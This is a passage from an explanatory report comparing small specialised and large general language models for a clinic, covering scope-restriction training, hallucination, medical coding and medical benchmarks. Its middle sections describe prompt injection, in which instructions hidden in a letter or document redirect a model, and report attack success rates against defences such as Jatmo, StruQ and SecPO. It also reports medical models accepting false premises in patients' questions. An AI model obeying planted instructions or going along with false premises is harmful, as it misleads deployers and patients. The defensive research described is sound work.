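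Unlike the narrow training described in the previous section, this kind seems to have improved instruction following. The 43-billion-parameter model's score on RuLES, a test of obeying rules in games and security scenarios, rose from 0.50 to 0.69. This is probably because the training data contained 540 different system prompts, and the right reply always depended on the prompt. The model was practising how to obey whatever limits the deployer sets, a general skill it could apply to a bank it had never encountered. Training on one clinic's bookings would not give it that practice.

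This training sometimes fails. Lei and colleagues used LoRA to train two models on 2,000 questions, half valid and half off-topic, for ten assistants. Qwen-3 4B's overall score fell from 50.92 to 8.89 because its refusal rate for plainly off-topic questions fell from 59.57 to 2.91 per cent. Gemma-3 27B accepted more valid questions and refused more of the disguised off-topic ones, but its refusal rate for plainly off-topic questions fell from 94.22 to 53.58 per cent, and its overall score fell from 63.78 to 58.20.

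The two studies differ in too many ways to say why one succeeded and the other failed. Sreedhar and colleagues trained for up to five passes over whole conversations, while Lei and colleagues trained for one pass over single questions. For valid questions, Lei and colleagues also used training answers that the same models had written without a system prompt, so half of the examples may have taught the models to reply as if they had no assigned job.

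NVIDIA later used the same data to train a model that only judges scope. According to its published description, *Llama 3.1 NemoGuard 8B Topic Control*, the model reads the system prompt and the conversation and returns either "on-topic" or "off-topic". NVIDIA reports strong results outside the nine training fields but still recommends thorough testing there. A deployer can run such a filter beside an assistant of any size. One reason to do so is that a single-purpose assistant can drift off its subject over a long conversation, even after careful prompting or fine-tuning (Mallagundla and Patel, 2026, *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*).

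### Models that can do only one thing

A filter with two possible outputs cannot itself give medical advice, and the same is true of any classifier with a fixed list. In the clinic's six-category sorter, the last layer computes a number s for each category and converts these numbers into probabilities:

P(category k) = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

A classifier with six categories can only choose among those six, so no message can make it write a sentence. This is a stronger guarantee than any refusal rate in *OffTopicEval*, and it does not depend on the model's size. Constrained decoding can restrict a frontier model in the same way.

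As with constrained decoding, the output can still be wrong. Because the six probabilities always add up to one, a question about blood thinners will receive one of the six labels. If none of them means "other", the question might end up among the prescription renewals, and staff would not know that the classifier had not been trained on anything like it. Adding an "other" category helps, but the model still has to identify off-topic messages, which is a milder form of the same problem. A sender could also word a routine message so that the classifier labels it urgent.

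Many jobs need free text, such as a summary of a patient's letter, which a model limited to a fixed list of answers cannot write. Jatmo ("jack of all trades, master of one"), a method from 2024, is meant to keep the protection that comes from a model being unable to do other tasks, even when it writes free text. The method addresses prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in material that the model has to process. A general assistant has learned to follow instructions wherever they appear, so it may obey an instruction in the patient's letter when it should only summarise the letter.

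Jatmo skips instruction tuning and fine-tunes a base model on a single task. The training examples pair inputs with finished outputs, such as letters with summaries, and contain no instructions. The model learns to turn a letter into a summary, so it should treat a command in the letter as more text to summarise. Early results were good. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024), whose four authors had all worked on Jatmo, reports that Jatmo cut the success rate of attacks that place commands in the input to below 1 per cent.

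Suri and McCrae (2025) ran a harder test in *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* and got a less favourable result. Three models trained in this way obeyed planted instructions in about 10 to 25 per cent of trials, while a version of GPT-3.5 tuned on the same task obeyed them in every trial. GPT-3.5 was already an old model, so its failure is weak evidence about current ones.

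The specialised models also wrote poorer summaries than GPT-3.5. They scored between 0.29 and 0.43 on a measure of overlap with reference summaries, from 0 to 1, while GPT-3.5 scored 0.88. The gap probably overstates the difference in quality, because GPT-3.5 had written the references. Size did not predict safety among the three specialised models. The one with 0.5 billion parameters obeyed in about 10 per cent of trials, the one with 7 billion in about 11 per cent, and the one with 4 billion, which wrote the best summaries of the three, in 25 per cent.

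Suri and McCrae suggest that base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions, still learn to do so to some extent from ordinary web text, which is full of tutorials and of questions followed by answers. If so, a text generator fine-tuned for one task can still depart from it. Fine-tuning only makes other behaviour less likely, whereas restricting a model to a fixed list of outputs rules it out.

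With Jatmo, the deployer also needs a separate model for each task. Changing a rule means retraining that model, because it won't follow a new line in a system prompt.

### Teaching general models to tell instructions from data

StruQ aims for similar protection without giving up general use. A language model usually receives the deployer's instructions and outside material as one continuous text, so it can confuse one with the other. Early payphones had a similar problem. They sent control signals along the same line as the caller's voice, so a caller could phone for free by whistling the right tone, until telephone companies separated the signals from the voice.

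StruQ separates the deployer's instructions from the data in two steps. Software first puts them in different parts of the input, using reserved markers, and removes anything in the data that imitates a marker. Chen and colleagues then train a base model to follow instructions, including examples where the data part contains an extra instruction and the correct reply ignores it. The resulting model can do many tasks and is meant to follow instructions only from the deployer's part. In tests on Llama and Mistral models, hand-written attacks succeeded less than 2 per cent of the time, with little or no loss of general quality. The strongest automated attack still succeeded 58 per cent of the time against the Llama model, down from 97 per cent.

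Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, improved on this approach. An ideal model would respond to a document with a planted instruction exactly as the original model responds to the same document without it:

p_ideal(reply | document with planted instruction) = p_original(reply | clean document)

The researchers plant the instructions themselves during training, so they always have the clean document and can calculate the right-hand side. An earlier method kept the model close to the original model's behaviour on the contaminated document, which was the behaviour it was supposed to lose. *SecPO* instead uses the original model's behaviour on the clean document as the reference. It also trains on much stronger attacks, which another model improves over many rounds.

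The researchers applied the method to two general models and tested each with three kinds of automated attack. A single successful attempt counted as a failure, whether the attack allowed 10 attempts or up to 800.

| General model | Attacks that succeeded, before training (%) | After training (%) | Average on general tests, before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 99.6 | 10.5 | 46.9 | 47.5 |
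| Qwen3.6 27B | 99.4 | 9.2 | 88.9 | 89.1 |

The two models ended up almost equally resistant, although one is far more capable and more than three times the size of the other. Neither lost any general ability. The attack figures look similar to those for the Jatmo models, but the test was much harsher, because Suri and McCrae measured the share of single attempts that succeeded. A general model can therefore gain at least some of the protection that narrowness is meant to give Jatmo models, and still follow a new instruction from its deployer.

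In realistic agent tasks, planted instructions succeeded against the trained 27-billion-parameter model in 7.6 per cent of cases, down from 50.8 per cent before training. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were 8.1 and 20.8 per cent. Each model ran in different agent software, so the ranking is uncertain, but the 27-billion-parameter model, which a hospital could run on its own servers, was at least in the same range as the two frontier models.

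This protection depends on the system being able to distinguish trusted text from untrusted text, and *SecPO* assumes that the user is honest. It works for a referral letter that a patient uploads, because the software can mark the whole letter as data. If the patient asks the assistant directly about a blood thinner, the protection does not help, because the question is a genuine request from the user. The assistant still has to recognise that answering it is not its job.

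## Hallucination in small specialised and large general models

An assistant can stay within its assigned role and still say something false. Suppose a patient asks a clinic's booking assistant whether the Saturday clinic has a lift, and the assistant says yes without any record to consult. Staff then ask it to summarise a referral letter, and it adds an allergy the letter never mentions. Finally, it attaches a nonexistent diagnosis code to the booking.

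Researchers call all of these hallucinations, but they have different causes. The answer about the lift depends on what information the model can recall and whether it indicates when it lacks the answer. The summary depends on how closely the model follows the letter's contents, and the code depends on whether anything restricts the model to the official list. Size and specialised training affect each task differently, so a single "hallucination rate" is a poor guide for choosing a model.

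### How many facts the weights can hold

A model that answers from memory must store the facts in its parameters. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) measured how much models can store, using controlled sets of simple facts, such as a country's capital, and found a limit of about 2 bits per parameter. One bit records the answer to one yes-or-no question, so recording which of 1,024 doctors signed a letter takes 10 bits. At that limit, a model with 7 billion parameters can store about 14 billion bits, which by the study's estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together.

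*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites another estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter. Whichever figure is right, capacity grows in proportion to size. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) found the same linear relation for facts from Wikidata, a public database. The link is close enough that *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* uses factual recall to estimate the size of models whose makers don't disclose it.

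Under these limits, even a small model seems to have plenty of room for one subject, but it needs many repetitions to store each fact. If a fact takes 100 bits, a million facts take 100 million bits, less than 2 per cent of what a 3-billion-parameter model could hold. According to *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), models reach 2 bits per parameter when each fact appears 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit when each appears 100 times. A model may therefore fail to store a fact that appears on only a handful of web pages, even if it has room to spare.

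Specialised training could improve recall by repeating the facts of one field often enough for the model to learn them. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization* suggests such training for rare facts, along with retrieval, in which software finds relevant documents and puts them in the prompt. The facts about the clinic are few enough to fit in the prompt all at once.

### Tuning on facts the model does not know

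Fine-tuning usually involves far fewer repetitions, and it can damage what a model already knows. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied this with a version of Google's PaLM 2. To find out which facts the model knew, they first collected 170 answers to each question, using ten different sets of worked examples, and classed the fact as unknown if none of the answers was correct.

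They then trained the model on question sets with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on other questions. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the familiar ones, and its accuracy on the test fell as it learned them. A simple equation fitted the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer during training, and U is the same share for unknown facts. A model that has fully learned a set of only known facts should score about 44 per cent (36.9 + 7.3). If half the facts are unknown, it should score about 36 per cent (36.9 + 3.65 − 4.15).

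Accuracy fell most when every training fact was unknown to the model. It was 37.5 per cent when the researchers stopped training early, but 25.8 per cent once the model had learned the whole set. On questions that the original model had consistently answered correctly, accuracy fell from 95.6 to 55.8 per cent.

Gekhman and colleagues suggest that such training teaches a model to guess. Suppose a training example asks where Dr Lee qualified and gives the answer "Leeds", but the model knows nothing about Dr Lee. The cross-entropy loss still rewards the model for producing "Leeds". After thousands of such examples, it may learn to name a plausible place whenever someone asks where a person qualified. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question absent from the training data, which supports this explanation. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related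 finding that tuned models answer unfamiliar questions in the style of the unfamiliar examples they trained on.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found evidence for another cause. They reproduced the effect in models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In the smallest, accuracy on known facts fell by about 15 percentage points from its peak, but accuracy held steady when the training data contained only familiar facts.

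They then taught the model which countries some invented places were in. Some had names pieced together from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers. The model learned both kinds completely. After it was taught a million facts about places with pieced-together names, its accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points. With random identifiers, its accuracy never fell by more than 4 points.

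Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with similar old ones, so learning "Bergadena is in Greece" also makes the model more likely to place Milan in Greece. If the model had simply learned to guess, both kinds of name should have done similar damage. Limited space doesn't explain the difference either, since a million identifiers also take up space. The researchers tested only one type of fact, so guessing may still contribute elsewhere. A clinic's new facts would be the more harmful kind, because its doctors have ordinary surnames.

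Two remedies worked. The first penalises the model for drifting from an earlier copy of itself, much like the replay method of Shi and colleagues. It cut the loss from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new facts. LoRA gave little protection in the same test. The second remedy trains only the attention layers, which pass information between words. The model then learned almost none of the new facts but kept 93 per cent accuracy on the old ones, so this remedy would suit a clinic that only wants to teach its assistant a format.

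### Knowing more and guessing less

Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answer to every unknown training question with "I don't know". With early stopping, the resulting model attempted 58.7 per cent of the test questions and got 61.8 per cent of those right, while the ordinary version attempted them all and got 43.0 per cent right. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 57.0 to about 22 per cent, but correct answers also fell, from 43.0 to about 36 per cent.

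Longer answers show a similar trade-off. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) removed claims from the training answers if they fell outside the existing knowledge of their 4-billion-parameter base model. Another model wrote five questions about each claim, and the base model answered each question twice. The researchers kept the claim if at least two questions drew a supporting answer and no more than two drew a contradicting one.

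They then asked the tuned models for biographies of 500 people. Evidence supported 36.0 per cent of the claims after ordinary training and 56.2 per cent after training on the filtered answers, but refusals rose from 4 to 252. The totals imply that unsupported claims fell by nearly 80 per cent, from about 9,000 to 2,000, while supported claims fell by half, from 5,061 to 2,561.

Better training can ease the trade-off without a bigger model. The developer's own assistant of the same size refused almost as often (243 times) but made 6,100 supported claims, or 60.5 per cent of its total.

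Any comparison of models therefore needs to count correct answers and abstentions separately. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics that does so. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its main measures are:

accuracy = correct / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

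net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

The denominator of the hallucination rate leaves out questions the model answered correctly. A model can therefore get a low rate by declining to answer most questions, even if it can answer few correctly. The table shows this for two invented models that each get 1,000 questions and give no partly correct answers.

| | Large model | Small model |
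|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 700 | 150 |
| Wrong answers | 200 | 85 |
| "I don't know" | 100 | 765 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 15% |
| Hallucination rate | 200/300 = 67% | 85/850 = 10% |
| Share of attempted answers that are correct | 700/900 = 78% | 150/235 = 64% |
| Net score | 50 | 6.5 |

The small model has a much lower hallucination rate than the large one, but the answers it does give are less likely to be right. It also gives fewer wrong answers in total, so it could be the better choice if errors do enough harm. If a wrong answer does w times as much harm as a correct one does good, the large model's net benefit is 700 − 200w and the small model's is 150 − 85w, so the small model is better only if w is more than about 4.8. Even then, the deployer could first try instructing the large model to decline more often.

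Real models show the same separation between knowledge and restraint. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79 per cent, and the highest net score, at 67. These figures imply that it answers about 12 per cent of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21 per cent it fails to answer correctly, so the most knowledgeable model is far from the most cautious. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4 per cent each, followed by LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, at 8 per cent.

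Small models have done even better on this measure. On the previous version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1 per cent, for MiniCPM5-1B. In October 2026, the company removed questions that had become too easy. This lowered most models' scores, so results from the two versions are not directly comparable.

Being small does not make a model cautious, however. *Faster Reasoning at the Edge* reports a net score of −83 for LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking, an earlier model from the developer of LFM3, so it must have answered at least 83 per cent of the questions wrongly. LFM3-1.7B's rate of 8 per cent means it answered no more than 8 per cent wrongly. The two models are similar in size, and the change of questions cannot plausibly explain such a gap, so the difference probably comes from how the developer trained them.

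Among the older models, Qwen3-8B scored −66 and the much larger DeepSeek v3.2 scored −23. In 2024, the biomedical benchmark DAHL found that gains in factual accuracy flattened above 7 to 8 billion parameters, but the models it tested are now long out of date.

These leaderboard results compare general models, so they do not show what specialised training would add. Liquid AI, which makes the LFM models, advises against using LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking for tasks that depend heavily on knowledge. It recommends the model for extracting data and for answering from retrieved documents.

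### Keeping to a supplied text

When the facts are in a supplied document, the model's storage capacity should matter much less. The model has to find the relevant passages, which may be far apart, and keep anything else it has learned out of its answer. A larger model should understand the document better, but it also has more outside knowledge to add. Specialised training could teach a model to leave that knowledge out if every training summary kept strictly to its source. Summaries that included background missing from the source would teach the model to add it.

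Vectara, which sells software for answering questions from documents, runs a well-known leaderboard for this task. Each model summarises a set of articles under instructions to use only the given text and draw no inferences. Vectara's own detector then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. An outside fact can therefore count against a model even if it is true. In the clinic's case, a summary that added a correct allergy from another source would still misrepresent the letter.

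Small models have scored well on this test since its early days. Intel's *Do Smaller Models Hallucinate More?*, first published on Vectara's website, pointed to the low hallucination rate of Intel's own 7-billion-parameter model. But the original test had only 1,000 articles, and the top models' scores had begun to move closer together. Vectara replaced those articles with more than 7,700 others, some as long as 32,000 tokens, in fields such as law, medicine and finance. About half are complex texts, such as technical manuals.

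Hallucination rates rose on Vectara's new test, and the small commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate at launch, at 3.3 per cent. More capable models had higher rates. Gemini 3 Pro, released shortly before the test, was at 13.6 per cent, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10 per cent. DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard* records an update in May 2026, so these figures describe the models of late 2025 and not today's frontier.

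The results do not show a general advantage for small models either. Two large models, Mistral Large and DeepSeek v3.2, came close behind Flash-Lite. Vectara also counts any model below 32 billion parameters as small, which includes many that would not run on an ordinary laptop.

Several of the models with high hallucination rates reason before they answer. Fu and colleagues found that longer reasoning can make a model less likely to obey a constraint. It may also make a model less likely to obey an instruction to draw no inferences, which could explain the high rates, but Vectara's comparison does not test this.

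Summary length may account for some of the differences. If each statement has a 1 per cent chance of being unsupported, and errors occur independently, about 3 per cent of three-statement summaries will contain an error, compared with nearly 10 per cent of ten-statement ones. Vectara reports average summary length but does not adjust the rate for it. The rate also excludes articles that a model declines to summarise. This matters less for the main ranking, which includes only models that summarised at least 95 per cent of the articles.

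Vectara has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells the detector and a program that corrects hallucinations. It also keeps the articles private so that developers cannot train on them, which makes independent checks difficult. Automatic detectors make mistakes, especially on subtle cases, so a gap of one or two points is weak evidence of a real difference. The clinic would learn more by checking summaries of its own letters by hand.

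### Choosing codes from a fixed vocabulary

A model that picks codes from an official list must produce codes that exist, but it does not need broad knowledge of the world or an elegant style. A classifier limited to the list always produces real codes. A general model writes a code one fragment at a time, so it can produce a plausible number that nobody has assigned. A larger model may memorise more codes, but its size does not guarantee that it will use only real ones.

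*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on finding medical terms in hospital discharge summaries and giving each one its code from SNOMED CT, an international vocabulary of medical concepts. The test set had 68 summaries with 24,087 coded terms.

The researchers used four settings. In the end-to-end setting, a model had to find the terms, give their exact character positions and write the codes from memory. In the mention setting, it only had to copy out each term, and software worked out the position. In the oracle setting, it received the correct positions and supplied only the codes.

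The models could look codes up only in the retrieval setting. There, the model copied out the terms, a search program found the five SNOMED entries closest in meaning to each, and the model chose one. The table compares this setting with the mention setting and with two task-specific systems. F1 again combines correctness with coverage. Character overlap measures how well the coded stretches of text match the correct ones, averaged over concepts.

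| System | Could look codes up? | Invented codes (% of codes given) | F1 (%) | Character overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KIRI | Built on a dictionary | 0 | 77.61 | 50.49 |
| Amazon Comprehend Medical | Fixed vocabulary | 0 | 22.37 | 22.06 |
| GPT-5.2, mention | No | 13.61 | 55.44 | 5.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, mention | No | 10.89 | 61.21 | 8.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, mention | No | 17.79 | 44.14 | 4.78 |
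| GPT-5.2, retrieval | Yes | 0 | 18.67 | 11.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, retrieval | Yes | 0.003 | 22.64 | 14.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retrieval | Yes | 0.003 | 22.06 | 14.08 |

Without retrieval, between 10.89 and 19.34 per cent of the codes that the general models gave did not exist. If each distinct code is counted once, the range rises to 19.47 to 55.04 per cent, because the models made up many codes that they used only a few times. Retrieval removed almost all of the invented codes, and each Claude model produced just one.

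Retrieval lowered the overall accuracy of all three models when measured by F1, but raised it when measured by character overlap. On both measures, the models remained far behind KIRI, an open-source system that won an earlier competition on the same task. Born and colleagues did not try to optimise the search, and a model cannot choose the right code if it is not among the five candidates. A better search might therefore narrow the gap.

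The comparison with KIRI is diagonal, like many described earlier. KIRI had trained on 204 summaries from the same collection, and the frontier models had not. The results for Amazon's system show that a fixed vocabulary does not ensure accuracy. Amazon's system invented no codes, but in the mention setting it had a lower F1 than any of the frontier models, even though the researchers gave it credit if the right code was among its first five suggestions.

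The researchers work for Emtelligent, which sells a medical coding system. They used that system to revise the test's correct answers, and they acknowledge that this favours it. The table therefore omits the system, which scored an F1 of 89.85 per cent. The revision matters less for the count of invented codes, which depends only on the official list.

Software could easily catch most of the invented codes, because the last digit of a SNOMED code is a check digit calculated from the others, and the invented codes usually had the wrong one. In the end-to-end setting, 19.47 per cent of GPT-5.2's distinct codes did not exist, and 18.72 per cent broke the rules for forming a code. A lookup in the official list would catch the rest. Constrained decoding could prevent the model from writing invented codes at all, but the study did not test it.

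Removing invented codes would leave most errors in place. In the oracle setting, Claude Opus gave the correct code for 45.31 per cent of terms and an invented one for 13.57 per cent. For the remaining 41 per cent, it gave a real code with the wrong meaning. A clinic that checked only whether each code existed would miss these errors, which could do more harm than invented codes because they look valid in a patient's record.

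### The claim that focused data removes hallucination

Some vendors, including FICO, an American analytics company best known for credit scores, claim that a model trained on a narrow, carefully chosen dataset will not hallucinate. FICO's *Worried about Gen AI Hallucinations?* says that "focused language models" can "thwart hallucinations before they occur", and its title calls them a proven solution. The article gives no hallucination rate for FICO's models and does not compare them with a general model.

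FICO is partly right to blame hallucinations on subjects that the training data covers too thinly, which fits the evidence that models need many repetitions to store a fact. Building a model from chosen data also gives a company more control than fine-tuning someone else's. The company could repeat important facts, leave out unreliable sources and avoid some of the damage that Gekhman and colleagues found when fine-tuning introduced unfamiliar facts.

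But training only on true statements does not stop a model from producing false ones. Suppose every sentence in the clinic's data is correct, including "Dr Wood works on Tuesdays" and "Dr Khan works on Fridays". If a patient asks about a new doctor, Dr Lee, the model still assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, and the most probable is likely to be a day of the week. That calculation does not check whether the clinic has a Dr Lee. The model would have to learn when to say "I don't know", and a narrow set of correct statements does not teach that.

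Focused data also does not ensure that a model sticks to the contents of a letter it is given or uses only real codes. FICO warns that retrieval can increase hallucinations by disrupting what a model learned in training. In the SNOMED test, retrieval almost eliminated invented codes, but the models still did not code reliably.

FICO's product also gives each response a trust score, which measures how well the response matches the facts the company has chosen as reference points. The score would be unnecessary if the models never hallucinated. A clinic could use it to send low-scoring answers to staff, but the score would be useful only if the clinic knew how often high-scoring answers were wrong. FICO's article does not give that figure.

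## Evidence from medicine and law

Medicine offers independent tests of claims like FICO's, but people debating them often confuse medically trained models, small models and clinical products. A medically trained model has had further training on medical text and can be any size. Baichuan-M3, one of the strongest, has 235 billion parameters. A small model may have had no medical training. A clinical product combines a model with other software, such as a tool for searching the medical literature.

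In *Medicine*, Dennstädt reported for the German site heise that general models had beaten two clinical products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, which the headline called "specialized small language models". But *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes OpenEvidence as a large language model trained on medical literature, so comparing general models with it provides no evidence about small models.

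If a product like OpenEvidence beats a general model, the cause could be its medical training, its document search or the way it lays out an answer. A clinic that downloads a small medical model gets the training without the search or the layout.

### What medical training adds to accuracy

Two studies from 2023 seem to conflict. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* found that its small clinical models clearly outperformed large prompted ones, even when trained on few labelled examples. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* found that GPT-4 beat Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2 by a large margin on medical questions, without special medical training, once the researchers had improved the prompts.

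The two results are compatible. The small clinical models were trained on the task they were tested on, as the clinic's message sorter would be, while Med-PaLM 2 was trained on medicine more broadly. Both studies measured accuracy, and neither tested whether a model follows a deployer's instructions.

A fairer test of medical training compares models of the same size. *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024) did this at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and at each size a medical model beat the general LLaMA-2 on every reasoning dataset. GPT-4 beat all of these models, but it scored only 71.3 on finding disease names in text, while the best existing system scored 90.0.

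Later medical models faced stronger general models. *BRIDGE* (2025) tested 95 models on clinical text and found no overall advantage for the medical ones. MedGemma-27B, the best medical model on average across specialties, came 14th, although it beat several larger general models. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) notes that there is still no conclusive evidence that medical models consistently do better in daily practice.

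*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) compared medical models with the general models they were built from. It used 19 benchmarks whose answers software can check, such as exam questions and medical calculations. The scores below are win rates, which measure how often a model beats the others across the benchmarks.

| General model | Its win rate | Medical version | Its win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
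| Gemma 3 4B | 0.321 | MedGemma 4B | 0.378 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.461 | MedGemma 27B | 0.502 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.500 | Baichuan-M2 | 0.552 |
| Ling Flash 2.0 | 0.517 | AntAngelMed 100B | 0.552 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 0.603 | Baichuan-M3 | 0.598 |

Four of the five medical versions scored higher than the originals, but two of those gains are doubtful. Baichuan-M2's gain may come from reasoning, because it reasons before answering and the Qwen2.5 model does not. AntAngelMed shows almost no gain in another table in the same paper (0.489 against 0.487). Baichuan-M3 scored slightly lower than its original here, but higher on open-ended questions (0.568 against 0.516).

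The two Gemma rows give a rare comparison of small and large models with and without medical training. Medical training raised the small model's score by 0.057 and the large one's by 0.041, while the larger size added 0.140 without medical training and 0.124 with it. The small medical model therefore still scored 0.083 below the large general one.

The choice of general model can matter more than medical specialisation or size. Qwen3 4B Thinking, a small general model that reasons before it answers, had a win rate of 0.483, far above MedGemma 4B's and close to MedGemma 27B's. The frontier models of the time led the ranking, with Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 0.663.

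Exam questions can overstate what a model knows if it saw the answers in training. Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LiveMedBench*, therefore collected recent cases from online medical communities, where verified physicians had answered. They turned each physician's reply into a list of criteria with positive or negative weights:

score = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights), limited to the range from 0 to 1

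Suppose a patient reports chest pain. The list might award 10 points for sending the patient to emergency care and 5 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and deduct 10 for offering a routine appointment. A reply that only sends the patient to emergency care scores 10/15, or 0.67. If it also offers a routine appointment, it scores zero.

GPT-5.2 scored highest of the 38 models, at 39.2 per cent, and the best medical model, Baichuan-M3, scored 25.6 per cent. Yan and colleagues conclude that general models consistently outperform medical ones, but Baichuan-M3 beat some general models, including Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 18.3 per cent.

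The paper also describes small medical models as efficient for their size, because MedGemma 27B scored 5.9 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model, scored 6.4 per cent. But Qwen3-14B, a general model with about half as many parameters as MedGemma, scored 15.4 per cent. An OpenAI model graded the answers, which may have helped the GPT models, and the grader's scores correlated only moderately with physicians' scores (0.54).

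### Accepting false premises

Accuracy scores do not show whether a model invents facts or repeats someone else's mistake. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) tested models on a benchmark designed to provoke medical hallucinations. Recent general models such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 resisted hallucination well from the start, while earlier models, including medical ones, often did poorly. The medical models included Meditron and MedAlpaca, which date from 2023, so their age may explain their poor results as much as their training does.

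Cao and Peng (2026) offer a more recent comparison in *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination Across 5 Modalities*, using models that answer questions about medical images. Their 1,000 questions fall into four equal groups. Ordinary questions test whether a model can interpret the image. Mismatched questions concern a different kind of image from the one supplied. The remaining questions contain a false claim, which is an unspoken assumption in one group and an explicit suggestion in the other.

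| Percentage correct | Ordinary | Mismatched | False assumption | False suggestion | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (general) | 42.8 | 48.8 | 52.0 | 17.6 | 40.3 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B (medical) | 22.8 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B (general) | 64.8 | 97.6 | 74.8 | 19.6 | 64.2 |
| MedGemma-4B (medical) | 51.2 | 52.4 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 27.0 |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 51.2 | 86.0 | 70.0 | 21.2 | 57.1 |

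At both 4 and 7 billion parameters, the general model did better than the specialised one on every type of question. MedGemma-4B scored 13.6 points below Qwen3-VL-4B on ordinary questions, but more than 72 points below it on questions that contained false assumptions. MedGemma-4B could often interpret an image, but it almost never objected to a false assumption, so in a clinic such a model might answer a patient's mistaken question without correcting the mistake.

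The larger MedGemma did no better on ordinary questions, but it caught 70 per cent of the false assumptions. In this family, size seems to help more with challenging false assumptions than with interpreting images. Qwen3-VL-4B still had a higher overall score than MedGemma-27B, though the difference was not statistically significant.

These results are weaker evidence about the effect of medical training itself. Cao and Peng matched the models by size, but they did not test Gemma 3, the general model from which Google built MedGemma. Qwen3-VL may have been a better model to begin with. LLaVA-Med scored zero on 250 questions, which suggests that it responded the same way each time, such as by accepting the premise, or that there was a problem in reading its answers. A deployer could learn more by asking the same misleading questions of a medical model and the general model it was built from.

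In *LiveMedBench*, Yan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 classify the failures in each model's 100 worst answers. Among the stronger text models, between 35 and 48 per cent of these failures came from ignoring the patient's circumstances, such as another illness or a reason to avoid a drug. Hallucinations and gaps in knowledge each accounted for no more than about 8 per cent.

### Applying guidelines and following instructions

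Another 22 to 32 per cent of those failures came from applying a guideline too broadly. The models that applied a rule about "velvet" to "velvetwood" made a similar error. Clinical protocols have many exceptions, so a model that always follows the general rule will sometimes break the protocol.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, tested whether models can both remember and apply guidelines. Physicians wrote three kinds of question in Chinese. The first asked what a guideline recommends. The second gave all the necessary information about a patient and asked a question that a guideline rule could settle. The third gave a complete laboratory report and left the model to work out what was wrong.

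All ten systems answered between 311 and 318 of the 319 guideline recall questions correctly. But when they had to apply a rule to a described patient, they earned between 29.2 and 65.8 per cent of the available points, and on laboratory reports between 18.2 and 44.7 per cent. An answer with any safety-critical error earned no points.

The two medical systems, Baichuan-M4 and OpenEvidence, had the highest overall scores, but their strengths differed. On explicit questions, Baichuan-M4 came first with 65.8 per cent, the next system scored 45.3, and OpenEvidence came seventh with 36.3. On laboratory reports, OpenEvidence came first and Baichuan-M4 second. A hospital that chose by the overall ranking could pick the weaker system for its own work.

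The setting may have put OpenEvidence at a disadvantage because the questions relied mainly on Chinese guidelines, and a correct answer based on international guidance may have earned no credit. Zhao and colleagues also used OpenEvidence through its website but most of the other systems through APIs. They submitted each question only once, so the scores do not measure how consistent the systems are.

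On laboratory reports, the systems lost some points for omissions rather than medical errors. Part of the score required an answer to state the relevant rule and name its source, but the prompt asked only for an interpretation of the case. The systems earned 16.5 per cent of these points on average, compared with 36.6 per cent of the points for applying the right rule to the patient. A deployer who wants sources would do better to ask for them in the prompt before concluding that a model cannot supply them.

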